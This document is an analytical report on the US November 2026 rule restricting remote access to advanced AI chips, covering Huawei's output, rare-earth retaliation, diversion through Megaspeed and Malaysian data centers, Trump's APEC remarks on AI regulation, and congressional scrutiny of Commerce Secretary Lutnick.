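How much these sales hurt Huawei depends on how many chips it can make. According to Rhodium Group, internal US government sources put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 Ascend AI chips. Others projected 700,000 or more because they included chips with parts that Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through two little-known Chinese design firms. Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips by that point in 2025. These are counts of chips, not measures of computing power,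 and they are too old to describe China's output in late 2026.

At either level, Huawei could not have met China's demand in 2025, so an H20 sold there that year was more likely to add to the country's computing power than to replace a Huawei chip. The H20 was poorly suited to training large models but good at running them once trained, which Rhodium Group considered arguably the more pressing bottleneck for China. Trump later approved the H200 partly because Huawei offered systems with similar performance, but that comparison leaves out how many of them Huawei could supply.

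### The risk of another trade war

China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for car motors, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, as the US and China raised tariffs on each other, China put seven rare earths under export control. Later that spring, BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate American export controls. Rhodium Group reports that China responded by restricting licenses for rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world.

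The dispute over the affiliates rule that autumn supports the same conclusion. The rule had been in effect for only about a month when the Trump administration committed to suspending it as part of a trade deal with China announced on 1 November 2025, according to International Trade Insights (2025). American officials therefore gave up a working export control, at least temporarily, to get a truce.

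Lutnick therefore had good reason to expect that China might retaliate against a new control. It is harder to say how much of China's retaliation in 2025 was a response to chip controls, because the two governments were also fighting over tariffs. The concessions also gave China more reason to retaliate against the next control, because the United States had already traded one away under pressure.

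The administration may have tried to limit the damage by extending that suspension in November 2026, a week before it released the remote-access rule. The extension lasts only until January, so the two governments will soon have to address the issue again.

### Costs for American companies and an opening for Huawei

The affiliates rule drew a similar complaint about licensing. Joseph Hoefer, an AI policy lobbyist for technology firms, warned that if American companies were busy "chasing ownership records" and waiting on licenses, the country "could end up stifling its own innovation", according to Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025). But a senior vice president at Exiger, a supply-chain risk company, said in the same article that the rule gave companies clarity.

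The delays at BIS in 2026 support Hoefer's argument, since license reviews were taking months even before the November rule. Morrison Foerster suggests that data center operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, which could add to their costs by leaving some chips idle when demand from one group falls.

Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data center business, fell by as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), citing The Edge Malaysia. The drop reflects investors' fears and may not last. SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in delayed or canceled AI cloud business is a better sign of disruption, although delayed contracts may still go ahead.

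These costs fall unevenly on American companies. Nvidia may lose sales, while American cloud companies may gain customers because they are exempt from the country-based license. The burden on friendly countries is therefore easier to show than a burden on American business as a whole.

The share of Nvidia's sales at stake is also hard to estimate. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, to customers billed in China, including Hong Kong. That figure predates the H20 restriction and mostly covers direct sales to China. If a Malaysian operator buys chips and rents them to a Chinese company, Nvidia's accounts do not show the sale as Chinese.

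Huawei could not meet demand in its home market in 2025, so it was in a poor position to take over foreign ones. A Malaysian operator whose license was late would probably have had to wait or lose the customer, because Huawei had few chips to spare. This protection for Nvidia weakens as Huawei's output grows. Anyone who defends the rule by arguing that Huawei cannot fill the gap therefore needs current production figures rather than estimates from 2025.

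### Renting the chips that China cannot import

BIS and Representative Michael Lawler argued that renting chips gave Chinese companies a way around the limits on shipments. Their argument is strongest for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could rent in Southeast Asia but not import. It is weaker for the H200, which the United States has been willing to license for export to China since January. The rule does not distinguish between the two chips, because its threshold depends on total computing power.

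Some Chinese companies may also have bought Blackwell chips abroad. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on questions about whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had acquired them through foreign subsidiaries without the required licenses. The opening appeared after the administration stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, which made the license requirement less clear for a year. BIS maintained that the requirement had been in place since 2023, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes the bureau's later guidance as closing an ambiguity created by the end of enforcement.

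There is no official total for renting, and the best indication of its scale is the reported shipment of 100,000 Nvidia chips for Oracle's deal with Tencent. If each chip were only as powerful as an H200, together they would provide more than 130 times the computing power at which the November rule requires a license. The shipment was also half the lower estimate of the number of chips Huawei could make in 2025. The report comes from unnamed sources and concerns one unusually large contract, so it can't be used to estimate a national total, but it does show that renting could add substantially to China's supply.

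The license requirement for five countries also affects operators with no Chinese customers. Some of the delayed business in SemiAnalysis's $12.58 billion figure may be theirs, so the figure isn't an estimate of renting by Chinese customers either.

Opponents of the rule could draw a good reply from the dependence argument, which is that a chip in Malaysia is easier to control than one in Shanghai. The United States can pressure the operator to cut off a Chinese tenant, as it is now doing, but it cannot recover a chip it has sold to China. Renting also keeps developers on CUDA. On this view, the United States should have preferred rentals to the H200 sales it approved. The weakness of this argument is that a tenant who trains a model on rented chips keeps the model after losing access to them.

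### Diversion through intermediaries

Estimates of the business done through Megaspeed vary widely, partly because they count different things. Reuters' figure of more than $4.8 billion covers the company's own purchases since June 2024, while The Information estimated that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang had enabled more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. In December, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) linked to another of the outlet's stories, which valued Megaspeed's Nvidia deals at $13 billion and connected the company to the Chinese firms Alibaba and Inspur.

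Megaspeed's accounts provide a partial check. They show assets of almost $3 billion in 2024, which makes purchases of several billion dollars over more than two years believable. Even $13 billion would be only a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, so Nvidia could have done without the business, but the chips would have added greatly to China's supply.

None of these totals measures smuggling. Megaspeed is also suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Renting out chips that stayed in Southeast Asia was generally legal before the November rule. Megaspeed denies any diversion, and BIS did not say that any had occurred when it listed the company.

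Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that his government had received no evidence that data center tenants had broken American rules by re-exporting chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), which republished a Reuters report. Two weeks later he told parliament that Malaysia did not know who was importing the chips. A government that does not know who the importers are would have trouble noticing that some of their chips had disappeared, so his first statement is weak evidence that diversion was rare.

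The clearest evidence that intermediaries matter comes from Rhodium Group, which describes how Huawei used the design firms Sophgo and PowerAir to illicitly obtain components for its own chips from TSMC. The higher projection for Huawei's 2025 output depends on those components. If that projection is right, the scheme may account for several hundred thousand AI chips. Part of Huawei's progress therefore came from evading export controls, which complicates the common claim that its progress proves the controls have failed.

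### Restricting one route and leaving another open

A control that Chinese companies can easily avoid may be worse than none, because American companies lose the sales and China still gets the computing power. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the US restricted sales of its H20 chip to China, while Chinese companies could rent faster chips abroad.

That is a good argument for treating sales and rentals alike, but the government could do that either by restricting rentals, as it did in November, or by no longer restricting sales. The case for restricting rentals also depends on whether the controls slow China down when they work. The evidence on this is mixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that competed with the world's best, and some observers concluded that the controls were pointless. But Rhodium Group points out that DeepSeek had trained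 the model on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy. The model's success is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese developers could do without American chips.

The November rule also leaves companies free to rent below the threshold or apply for a license to import H200s. BIS caps the volume of these imports and requires that production for China not take factory capacity away from American customers, according to the Federal Register (2026). These conditions are difficult to reconcile with the view that any large addition to China's supply of computing power is a threat.

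### How Nvidia and Malaysia responded to the rule

Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, as Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. This warning and the company's reported instruction to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries suggest that it chose to be cautious and leave any argument over the details for later. It had little choice, with its chief executive gone and investigators examining its relations with Megaspeed.

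Malaysia has a great deal at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Johari told operators to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction". He also said he would ask American officials to explain the licensing process and how the rule treats services to third parties. Others in Malaysia also wanted more guidance, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). On 19 November a deputy minister promised that chip shipments would be reviewed, with help from customs, for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

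After the United States listed Megaspeed and six related firms, Malaysia ordered the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to host the firms, lease them capacity or do business with them. According to The News International, Johari told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips because it could not enforce the rules without those names.

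Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating in parliament the same day. He said Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not let those conditions stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told Trump this in Manila, and had also told Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

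Anwar said that chips American companies produce in Malaysia could be exported only to the United States. Headlines presented this as partial acceptance of the November rule, but that rule mainly concerns chips arriving at data centers, and it does not ban Chinese investment. The rule is most likely to conflict with his position over packaging plants, which assemble and test finished chips and are a large part of Malaysia's semiconductor industry. It makes shipping advanced chips for Chinese designers without a license harder for these plants.

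### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

The government may soon know more about how much computing power Chinese companies rent and smuggle. License applications from data centers that already serve Chinese companies should give BIS a partial count of the rented computing power by February 2027. Megaspeed has promised a census of its chips, and a list of importers would let Malaysia check shipments against what data centers hold. Better figures on Huawei's output would help show whether Nvidia's sales displace Chinese chips or add to them.

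Officials also disagreed about whether to trade export controls for concessions from China. After talks with China in June 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". A few weeks later, Lutnick suggested that the US had allowed sales of the H20 chip to China in return for rare-earth magnets. Officials who consider chip controls essential to security will accept some retaliation to keep them, while those who see them as leverage will want to use them before China retaliates. More data would not resolve this dispute, because officials could know exactly how many chips Tencent rented abroad and still disagree about whether cutting it off was worth a shortage of magnets at American car factories.

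## Does Trump's warning against regulation that would "stifle" AI conflict with the rule?

The conflict is smaller than it first looked. On 19 November, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that the United States would not let regulation control or stifle AI. According to the fullest reports, he attacked "globalist" regulation, which suggests he meant international rules on developing AI. The November rule is an American limit on who can use American chips abroad, and none of the reports quotes him mentioning it. The rule conflicts more with his administration's effort to sell AI to Southeast Asia than with his speech.

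### The speech in Shenzhen

Trump was speaking in Shenzhen, where the Chinese leader Xi Jinping was hosting the annual summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. It was still the evening of 18 November in Washington, so the rule took effect a few hours after he spoke.

Trump began with AI, according to *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. He called it the biggest technological change since the industrial revolution and said the United States was proud to lead the world in it. He also urged some caution, saying AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management, according to ABC News' *Trump teases meeting with Putin and Xi, rejects AI regulation* (2026). In these reports, he doesn't explain what the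 bad elements were or who should manage them.

The excerpts of Trump's remarks that reporters circulated did not identify any executive action, bill or specific rule to withdraw, according to *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. The article relied on White House pool reports, which a few journalists at an event write for the rest of the press.

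Bloomberg drew the contrast between the speech and the chip rule. Its report, published by Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), says that Trump gave the warning "even as the US imposes new restrictions", but it does not quote him on those restrictions. He could have mentioned the rule in a passage that nobody quoted, but this is unlikely because such a remark would have been the best material for Bloomberg's story.

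### "Robust" or "globalist" regulation?

News outlets disagree about the most important word in Trump's warning. Bloomberg and IANS quote him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while ABC News, Anadolu and CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) report the phrase as "globalist regulation". The two words sound a little alike, and pool reporters write quickly, so several outlets could have repeated one reporter's mishearing.

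"Globalist" is more likely. Trump has used the word as an insult for years, and he was addressing foreign leaders. "Robust" is usually a compliment, so it would be an odd word to use when attacking regulation. Three outlets also reported "globalist", which is some evidence, although they may have had a common source.

"Robust regulation" could mean strict rules from any government, including Trump's own. "Globalist regulation" suggests rules that countries negotiate together or that international bodies set, and the November chip rule is not one of those.

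Whichever word he used, Trump was, taken literally, promising to block a rule that his own Commerce Department was about to put into effect. In the same sentence he opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", using his administration's name for AI, and days earlier BIS had announced the November rule as a measure on "SI" chips and servers. The rule took effect on schedule, so Commerce evidently did not take him literally.

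### What Trump said in September

Trump had taken much the same position two months earlier, when leading AI executives asked for a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said his company and its rivals must slow down. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down.

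Trump dismissed the idea on 13 September. He told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". He opposed slowing down because the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A day later, he claimed that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

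Trump's earliest prominent promise in these reports not to "stifle" AI came on 29 September, at the launch of a government chatbot in Washington. He said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also said the race with China had no "second place".

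During Xi's visit to Washington the week before, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump played this down as well, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

In all these remarks Trump was answering people who wanted American developers to slow down or governments to restrain them. He could oppose a slowdown without having any view on whether Chinese companies should be able to rent American chips.

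### The voluntary accord

Later on 29 September, Trump said that he and a large group of AI company leaders had signed a voluntary accord. It provides for internal and external reviews of the technology. Rugaber and colleagues reported that no further details were immediately available. Trump called this "self-policing" and said that the Justice Department and the FBI "automatically" provided regulation. The accord includes some of the outside scrutiny Amodei had asked for, but not the slowdown he had also requested.

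Joining the accord would not relieve a chip seller such as Nvidia of the need for an export license under the November rule.

| | Voluntary accord | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | AI companies that agreed to it | Anyone shipping covered chips, and some data center operators |
| What it is about | How companies review their technology | Who can get American computing power abroad |
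| Legal force | Voluntary | A license requirement |

Trump is evidently willing to accept some oversight of American AI companies if they agree to it, but he has not offered foreign data centers the same choice.

### What Trump said about Huang and his talks with Xi

Trump has been sympathetic to Jensen Huang, who had been close to him on AI policy. Huang sat on Trump's right at the White House lunch on 29 September and was among the executives who spoke to reporters afterward, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). After the scandal broke, Trump publicly repeated Huang's statement that he had not known the woman was a spy.

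Before his meeting with Xi on 19 November, Trump played down any plan to discuss the Nvidia scandal. But Business Standard reported in a headline that day that Trump said Huang had come up "briefly" in talks with Xi and called Huang's exit a "tragedy". The headline was online before the scheduled meeting, so Trump was presumably describing an earlier conversation, perhaps on the evening of 18 November, when Xi greeted him on his arrival in Shenzhen. It is unclear from the headline which of them raised the subject.

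"Tragedy" is a striking word for the departure of an executive whose conduct the FBI was investigating. Trump seems to have seen the departure mainly as a loss for Huang or Nvidia, though one word in a headline is weak evidence of how he saw the security risk.

Two published summaries of the talks do not mention the chip rule. By Russia's account, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, agreed at their three-way meeting to increase oil and gas production and reaffirmed that a nuclear war could have no winners, according to CBS News' *Trump, Xi and Putin sit down for a rare 3-way meeting* (2026). Xi called the meeting "fruitful" and told the United States to do "the right thing" on Taiwan, as ABC News' *Xi says China-US-Russia meeting was 'fruitful'* (2026) reported. Xi could still have complained about the rule in private, and China had an obvious interest in doing so.

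### Limits on building AI and limits on access to chips

The simplest way to reconcile the speech with the rule is to assume that Trump wants American companies to build AI freely and wants China to stay behind. His September statements support this reading, because he repeatedly cited the race with China as his reason for not restraining American developers. Denying Chinese companies computing power serves the same purpose.

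The rule also fits Trump's view, reported by ABC News, that current US laws are sufficient for the most advanced AI models. BIS issued it under the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in 2018. The rule doesn't limit the size or capability of the models American companies may train, and it exempts American-owned data centers from its country-based license requirement.

Trump's own record on chips counts against this explanation. He approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for a 25% surcharge, which he would hardly have done if his overriding aim were to deny China computing power. He has treated China's access as something he can sell or bargain over, at least for chips below the newest generation.

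The rule also restricts some American businesses, including Nvidia and cloud providers with large Chinese tenants abroad. Trump could defend these restrictions as necessary to stay ahead, but a company waiting for a license might well say the government was stifling it.

The costs are most awkward for his export policy. The United States is using an "SI Exports Program" to spread American AI in Southeast Asia, including through cooperation with the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei, according to *川普APEC峰會演講 強調美續促亞太和平、繁榮 還談到管理「不好的因素」* (楊, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of an Epoch Times report. In the Philippines, the defense department has signed a $37 million contract with an American company. The summary is a weak source for the details, but the policy it describes matches the administration's wish to encourage AI exports.

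Of the three countries, only Malaysia is on the rule's list of five. The US government is encouraging Malaysia to adopt American AI while requiring a license for most Malaysian companies that want the chips to run it. The two policies conflict less if American companies own the data centers and Malaysians buy the service from them, but Malaysian companies that want to own their chips benefit much less from that arrangement.

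### Approving controls while speaking against regulation

A less flattering explanation is that Trump lets his officials impose controls but distances himself from those controls in public. According to the account Axios published, he had approved action against suspected chip diversion three times since May. Yet he does not seem to have claimed credit for the rule in Shenzhen, and BIS's press release did not name him. In the days before the speech, the closest he came to discussing the subject was saying he understood "both sides" of the argument over Megaspeed. His sympathy for Huang, who had lobbied for looser limits, is also consistent with this explanation.

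This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reported approvals may not have covered remote access, and Trump did not criticize export controls in the reported parts of the speech. He criticized regulation that would hold AI back. Supporters of the rule would say it doesn't do that, because it changes who gets the chips rather than how fast the technology advances.

The accord is a better example of a gap between what Trump says and what he accepts. On the same day, he promised never to stifle AI and endorsed outside reviews of AI companies. Two weeks earlier, he had blamed "negative forces" for calls for more caution. He seems to object mostly to compulsory limits on American developers, and he may dislike the word "regulation" more than some of the measures it covers.

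### Speaking as Xi's guest

Trump probably left the rule out because of his audience. He was Xi's guest, on his second visit to China that year, and was about to meet him. 央视新闻's *特朗普说中国令人惊叹* ("Trump says China is amazing", 2026), a summary by Chinese state television, reports that he thanked Xi for a warm welcome and praised him as a remarkable leader. Describing a new measure to keep American chips from Chinese companies would have clashed with that friendly message.

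Trump had said much the same about regulation in Ireland and Washington, so he did not invent the position to please China. His host, Xi, instead urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In his own speech to the summit, Xi asked for stronger regional cooperation on digital infrastructure and data governance and offered $20 million to support APEC's work, IANS reported.

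If Trump did say "globalist", he was rejecting international AI rules in front of a leader who wanted more cooperation. The state television summary included his praise for China but nothing about AI.

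## Who will enforce the rule, and what do Congress and critics want?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will enforce the November rule, although other officials reportedly accuse the department's leaders of having resisted chip controls. Critics in both parties want Congress to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick under oath and to write some limits on chip exports into law. By early December 2026, Congress was close to adding three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, but apparently not the one that deals most directly with remote access.

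### Why so much depends on Commerce

BIS can refuse a license, fine a company or cut off its supply of American chips. The Justice Department can prosecute people who deliberately break export law, and it doesn't need Lutnick's agreement. But prosecution works poorly against a Malaysian operator that keeps a Chinese tenant after the deadline and has no staff or property in the United States. Such an operator has more reason to fear losing future chips, and Commerce decides whether to cut them off.

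Rentals are also harder to detect than shipments. Inspectors can count the servers in a building, but they cannot tell from the count who is using them remotely. BIS will need operators' customer records, honest checks by sellers, and permission from foreign governments to visit sites.

### The record that critics cite

Before it listed Megaspeed in November 2026, BIS had gone more than a year without adding any company to the Entity List, its best-known tool, according to a review by Axios. The gap followed the trade truce with China, so it may reflect a decision to avoid provoking China rather than neglect.

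Former Commerce officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. On 3 December, the network's *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported allegations that investigators looking into suspicious Nvidia exports in 2025 were so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers to China nearly stopped that year, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), and one former official said that cases "died inside Commerce."

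BIS employees were already accusing Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler of micromanagement in August 2025, so former employees, who may have grievances against the department, did not invent that complaint for the Nvidia scandal. The stalled cases are harder to interpret because BIS had also lost about a fifth of its staff. Frustrated investigators might turn to the FBI because their superiors were blocking them or because too few colleagues were left to finish the work.

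The New York Times reported that Kessler abruptly halted a Megaspeed investigation, but his reason is similarly unclear. The Times also reported that the Justice Department had requested the case from Commerce, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Commerce might have stopped its own work to avoid interfering with the prosecutors. But if Kessler halted the investigation before Justice asked for the case, the request doesn't explain his decision. The dates of the two events would do much to settle the question.

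Commerce's main response is its joint statement with Justice, which cited charges in six smuggling investigations. That does not refute the CBS account, because dozens of other investigations could still have stalled. A Commerce spokesperson said Lutnick looks forward to "clearing the air" about the department's work on chip diversion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*).

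### Cantor Fitzgerald and the data center in Malaysia

Lutnick ran the financial services firm Cantor Fitzgerald from 1996 until the Senate confirmed him in February 2025. He then transferred his stake to trusts for his adult children. His son Brandon chairs the firm, and another son, Kyle, sits on its board.

On 15 November 2026, Ana Swanson, Aaron Krolik and Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times that Cantor had worked with Southeast Asian data center companies that serve Chinese clients. One is Bitdeer, a Singaporean company building a data center called A201 in the Malaysian state of Johor. In 2026, Cantor acted as a sales agent for Bitdeer's offering of up to $1 billion in shares (Stanciuc, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*, 2026). An unnamed source told the Times that Bitdeer plans to supply computing power from the site to the Chinese internet company Tencent (Hindustan Times, *Howard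 Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule*, 2026).

These findings show a business relationship and a way Cantor could benefit from looser rules, since Bitdeer's shares would probably be easier to sell if Bitdeer could freely rent chips to Tencent. There is no evidence in them that Lutnick made any decision in order to help Cantor. The Hindustan Times asserts in its full headline that he pushed for looser rules "to benefit family business", but the Times, in its own headline, mentions only rules that "overlap" with that business.

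The November rule makes the overlap more important. Bitdeer's suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to the Johor site, whoever its customers are. If Tencent rented enough of those chips, it would trigger the second requirement. Lutnick's department would then decide an application that matters to a client of his sons' firm. The federal criminal conflict-of-interest law covers the finances of an official's spouse and minor children, but not those of adult children. Ethics regulations may still require Lutnick to stay out of a case if a close relative's involvement would make a reasonable person doubt his impartiality.

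Three House Democrats raised a second suspicion, about Cantor's Nvidia shares, in a letter to Brandon Lutnick on 17 November. Cantor cut its holding by about 49% between September 2025 and March 2026, while officials were examining Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Citing press reports, the Democrats alleged that Howard Lutnick's resistance to listing Megaspeed had supported Nvidia's share price during that period, and asked whether he had compromised national security to enrich his children (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026).

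According to the letter, Cantor held more than 3.5 million Nvidia shares, worth over $1.3 billion, when Lutnick was confirmed. But 3.5 million Nvidia shares were worth only about $500 million in February 2025, so the higher value may come from a later date or include other holdings.

The allegation about the shares is also weaker than the one about Bitdeer. Megaspeed accounted for a small part of Nvidia's revenue, so listing it would probably not have reduced the share price much by itself. Cantor still held hundreds of millions of dollars in Nvidia stock when the affair became public, which would be surprising if it had acted on advance knowledge of the scandal.

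Cantor denies the allegations, according to News Made Clear's *Democrats question Howard Lutnick’s chip decisions and Cantor ties* (2026), and Lutnick and the White House have denied wrongdoing. The Democrats asked for documents by 1 December but could not issue a subpoena because they were in the minority.

### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers have four main proposals:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
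|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the government control foreign access to American computing power through cloud services | The House passed it in January |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make exporters use a method of checking whether chips have gone to a forbidden destination | Apparently also part of the agreement |
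| MATCH Act | Replace bans on selling chipmaking equipment to particular companies with countrywide bans | Apparently also part of the agreement |

The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would cover some rentals that the November rule does not. The rule applies to chips going to overseas data centers, so a Chinese company can still rent chips that never leave the United States. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access wherever the chips are. It would also give remote-access controls a firmer legal basis than a regulation that BIS can rewrite.

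But the Senate would have to act before 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends and any bills it has not passed lapse.

The other three have better prospects because of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defense policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might fail on their own. In July lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China, and the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

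Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It was the first time Scott had signaled support for the bills, according to a Politico passage quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Both chambers must still pass the final text, and President Donald Trump must sign it.

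The AI Overwatch Act would change little at first, because the administration already keeps Blackwell chips from China, but it would prevent Trump and Commerce from changing that policy for at least 18 months. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in January would also let Congress review and block individual licenses for advanced chips, according to PYMNTS's *US Technology, Economic and Foreign Affairs Policies Collide* (2026). Neither provision would stop Commerce from approving too many licenses for data centers in Malaysia, unless lawmakers extended the review to those licenses.

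The Chip Security Act would give Commerce more responsibility. Under the version that the same committee passed in March, the Commerce Secretary would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, which could be either remote location verification or a program of on-site audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that Commerce could choose audits as the only check, and that "periodic" audits would give operators time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's wording does allow Commerce to rely on audits alone.

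Even reliable location checks would not reveal remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor is where its export license allows it to be. The checks would help find smuggled chips, but enforcing the November rule would still require information about customers.

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, opposes adding chip measures to the defense bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he argues that leaving them out would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

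### Bessent's objection to new legislation

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also opposed the legislation. "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced," he told Fox News on 15 November, Stanciuc reports. In a press release dated the same day, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC) with writing the November rule.

The remark seems odd, because his staff had just written a new rule. But he was talking about a bill in Congress, and he may have counted the unreleased rule among the rules the government already had. He also may not have been free to mention it, since BIS did not file the text until the next day.

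He also had reasons to prefer a regulation to a law. The administration can relax a regulation during talks with China, but only Congress can repeal a law. In November 2025 Bessent suggested that Blackwell chips could be ready for sale abroad in "12 or 24 months". If the AI Overwatch Act took effect in December 2026, it would block such sales to China until mid-2028.

Bessent's remark, "We just need them enforced", makes more sense as a complaint about Megaspeed than about remote access. BIS could have listed the company, and diverting chips was already illegal, but until 19 November many rentals broke no rule that Commerce could have enforced. If Bessent meant only the rules then in effect, he was overlooking the gap that his department had supposedly just helped to close. That would be slight evidence that he wasn't closely involved in drafting the rule, but not that his staff weren't.

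His position also leaves unsolved the practical problem of Commerce failing to use its powers. He blamed the department for that failure but opposed bills that would give it less choice about how to use them.

### What critics want from Lutnick

Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, called the rule "an important step" in keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands". He also said the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP. The rule is less strict than that, because Commerce can still approve licenses for data centers with Chinese customers.

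An editorial in the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, argued that Congress must make sure Lutnick enforces controls "he resisted", according to the summary in RealClearPolitics' *Congress Must Hold Lutnick To the New China Chip Rule* (2026).

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a broader inquiry, and in a letter of 3 December she asked for a joint public hearing of her committee and the Banking Committee. She wrote that China was getting advanced chips both by smuggling and "through transactions authorized by the Department of Commerce" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*, 2026). Stricter enforcement would not resolve her complaint about authorized sales, because Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

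Scott had first invited Lutnick to a public hearing on 10 December. The White House initially told Lutnick not to attend, according to three people familiar with the talks cited in EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026). On 1 December Scott threatened to compel him to testify, Lotz (2026) reports in *Lutnick reschedules Senate testimony, which now will be behind closed doors*. The next day the committee replaced the public hearing with a sworn, transcribed interview, to be held behind closed doors on 17 December, Stanciuc reported. After members of both parties objected, Lutnick offered to appear in public, and the Commerce Department then announced that he would testify publicly on 17 December.

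As of early December, Lutnick was still Commerce Secretary and had Trump's support. "He wants to, and he'll do very well," Trump said of Lutnick's testimony. The pressure on him is likely to continue after he testifies, because Elizabeth Warren, one of his critics, is due to take over the Banking Committee from Scott.

### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the first licenses

Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back as chief executive on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Bessent had urged the board in his 15 November interview to choose someone from outside the company.

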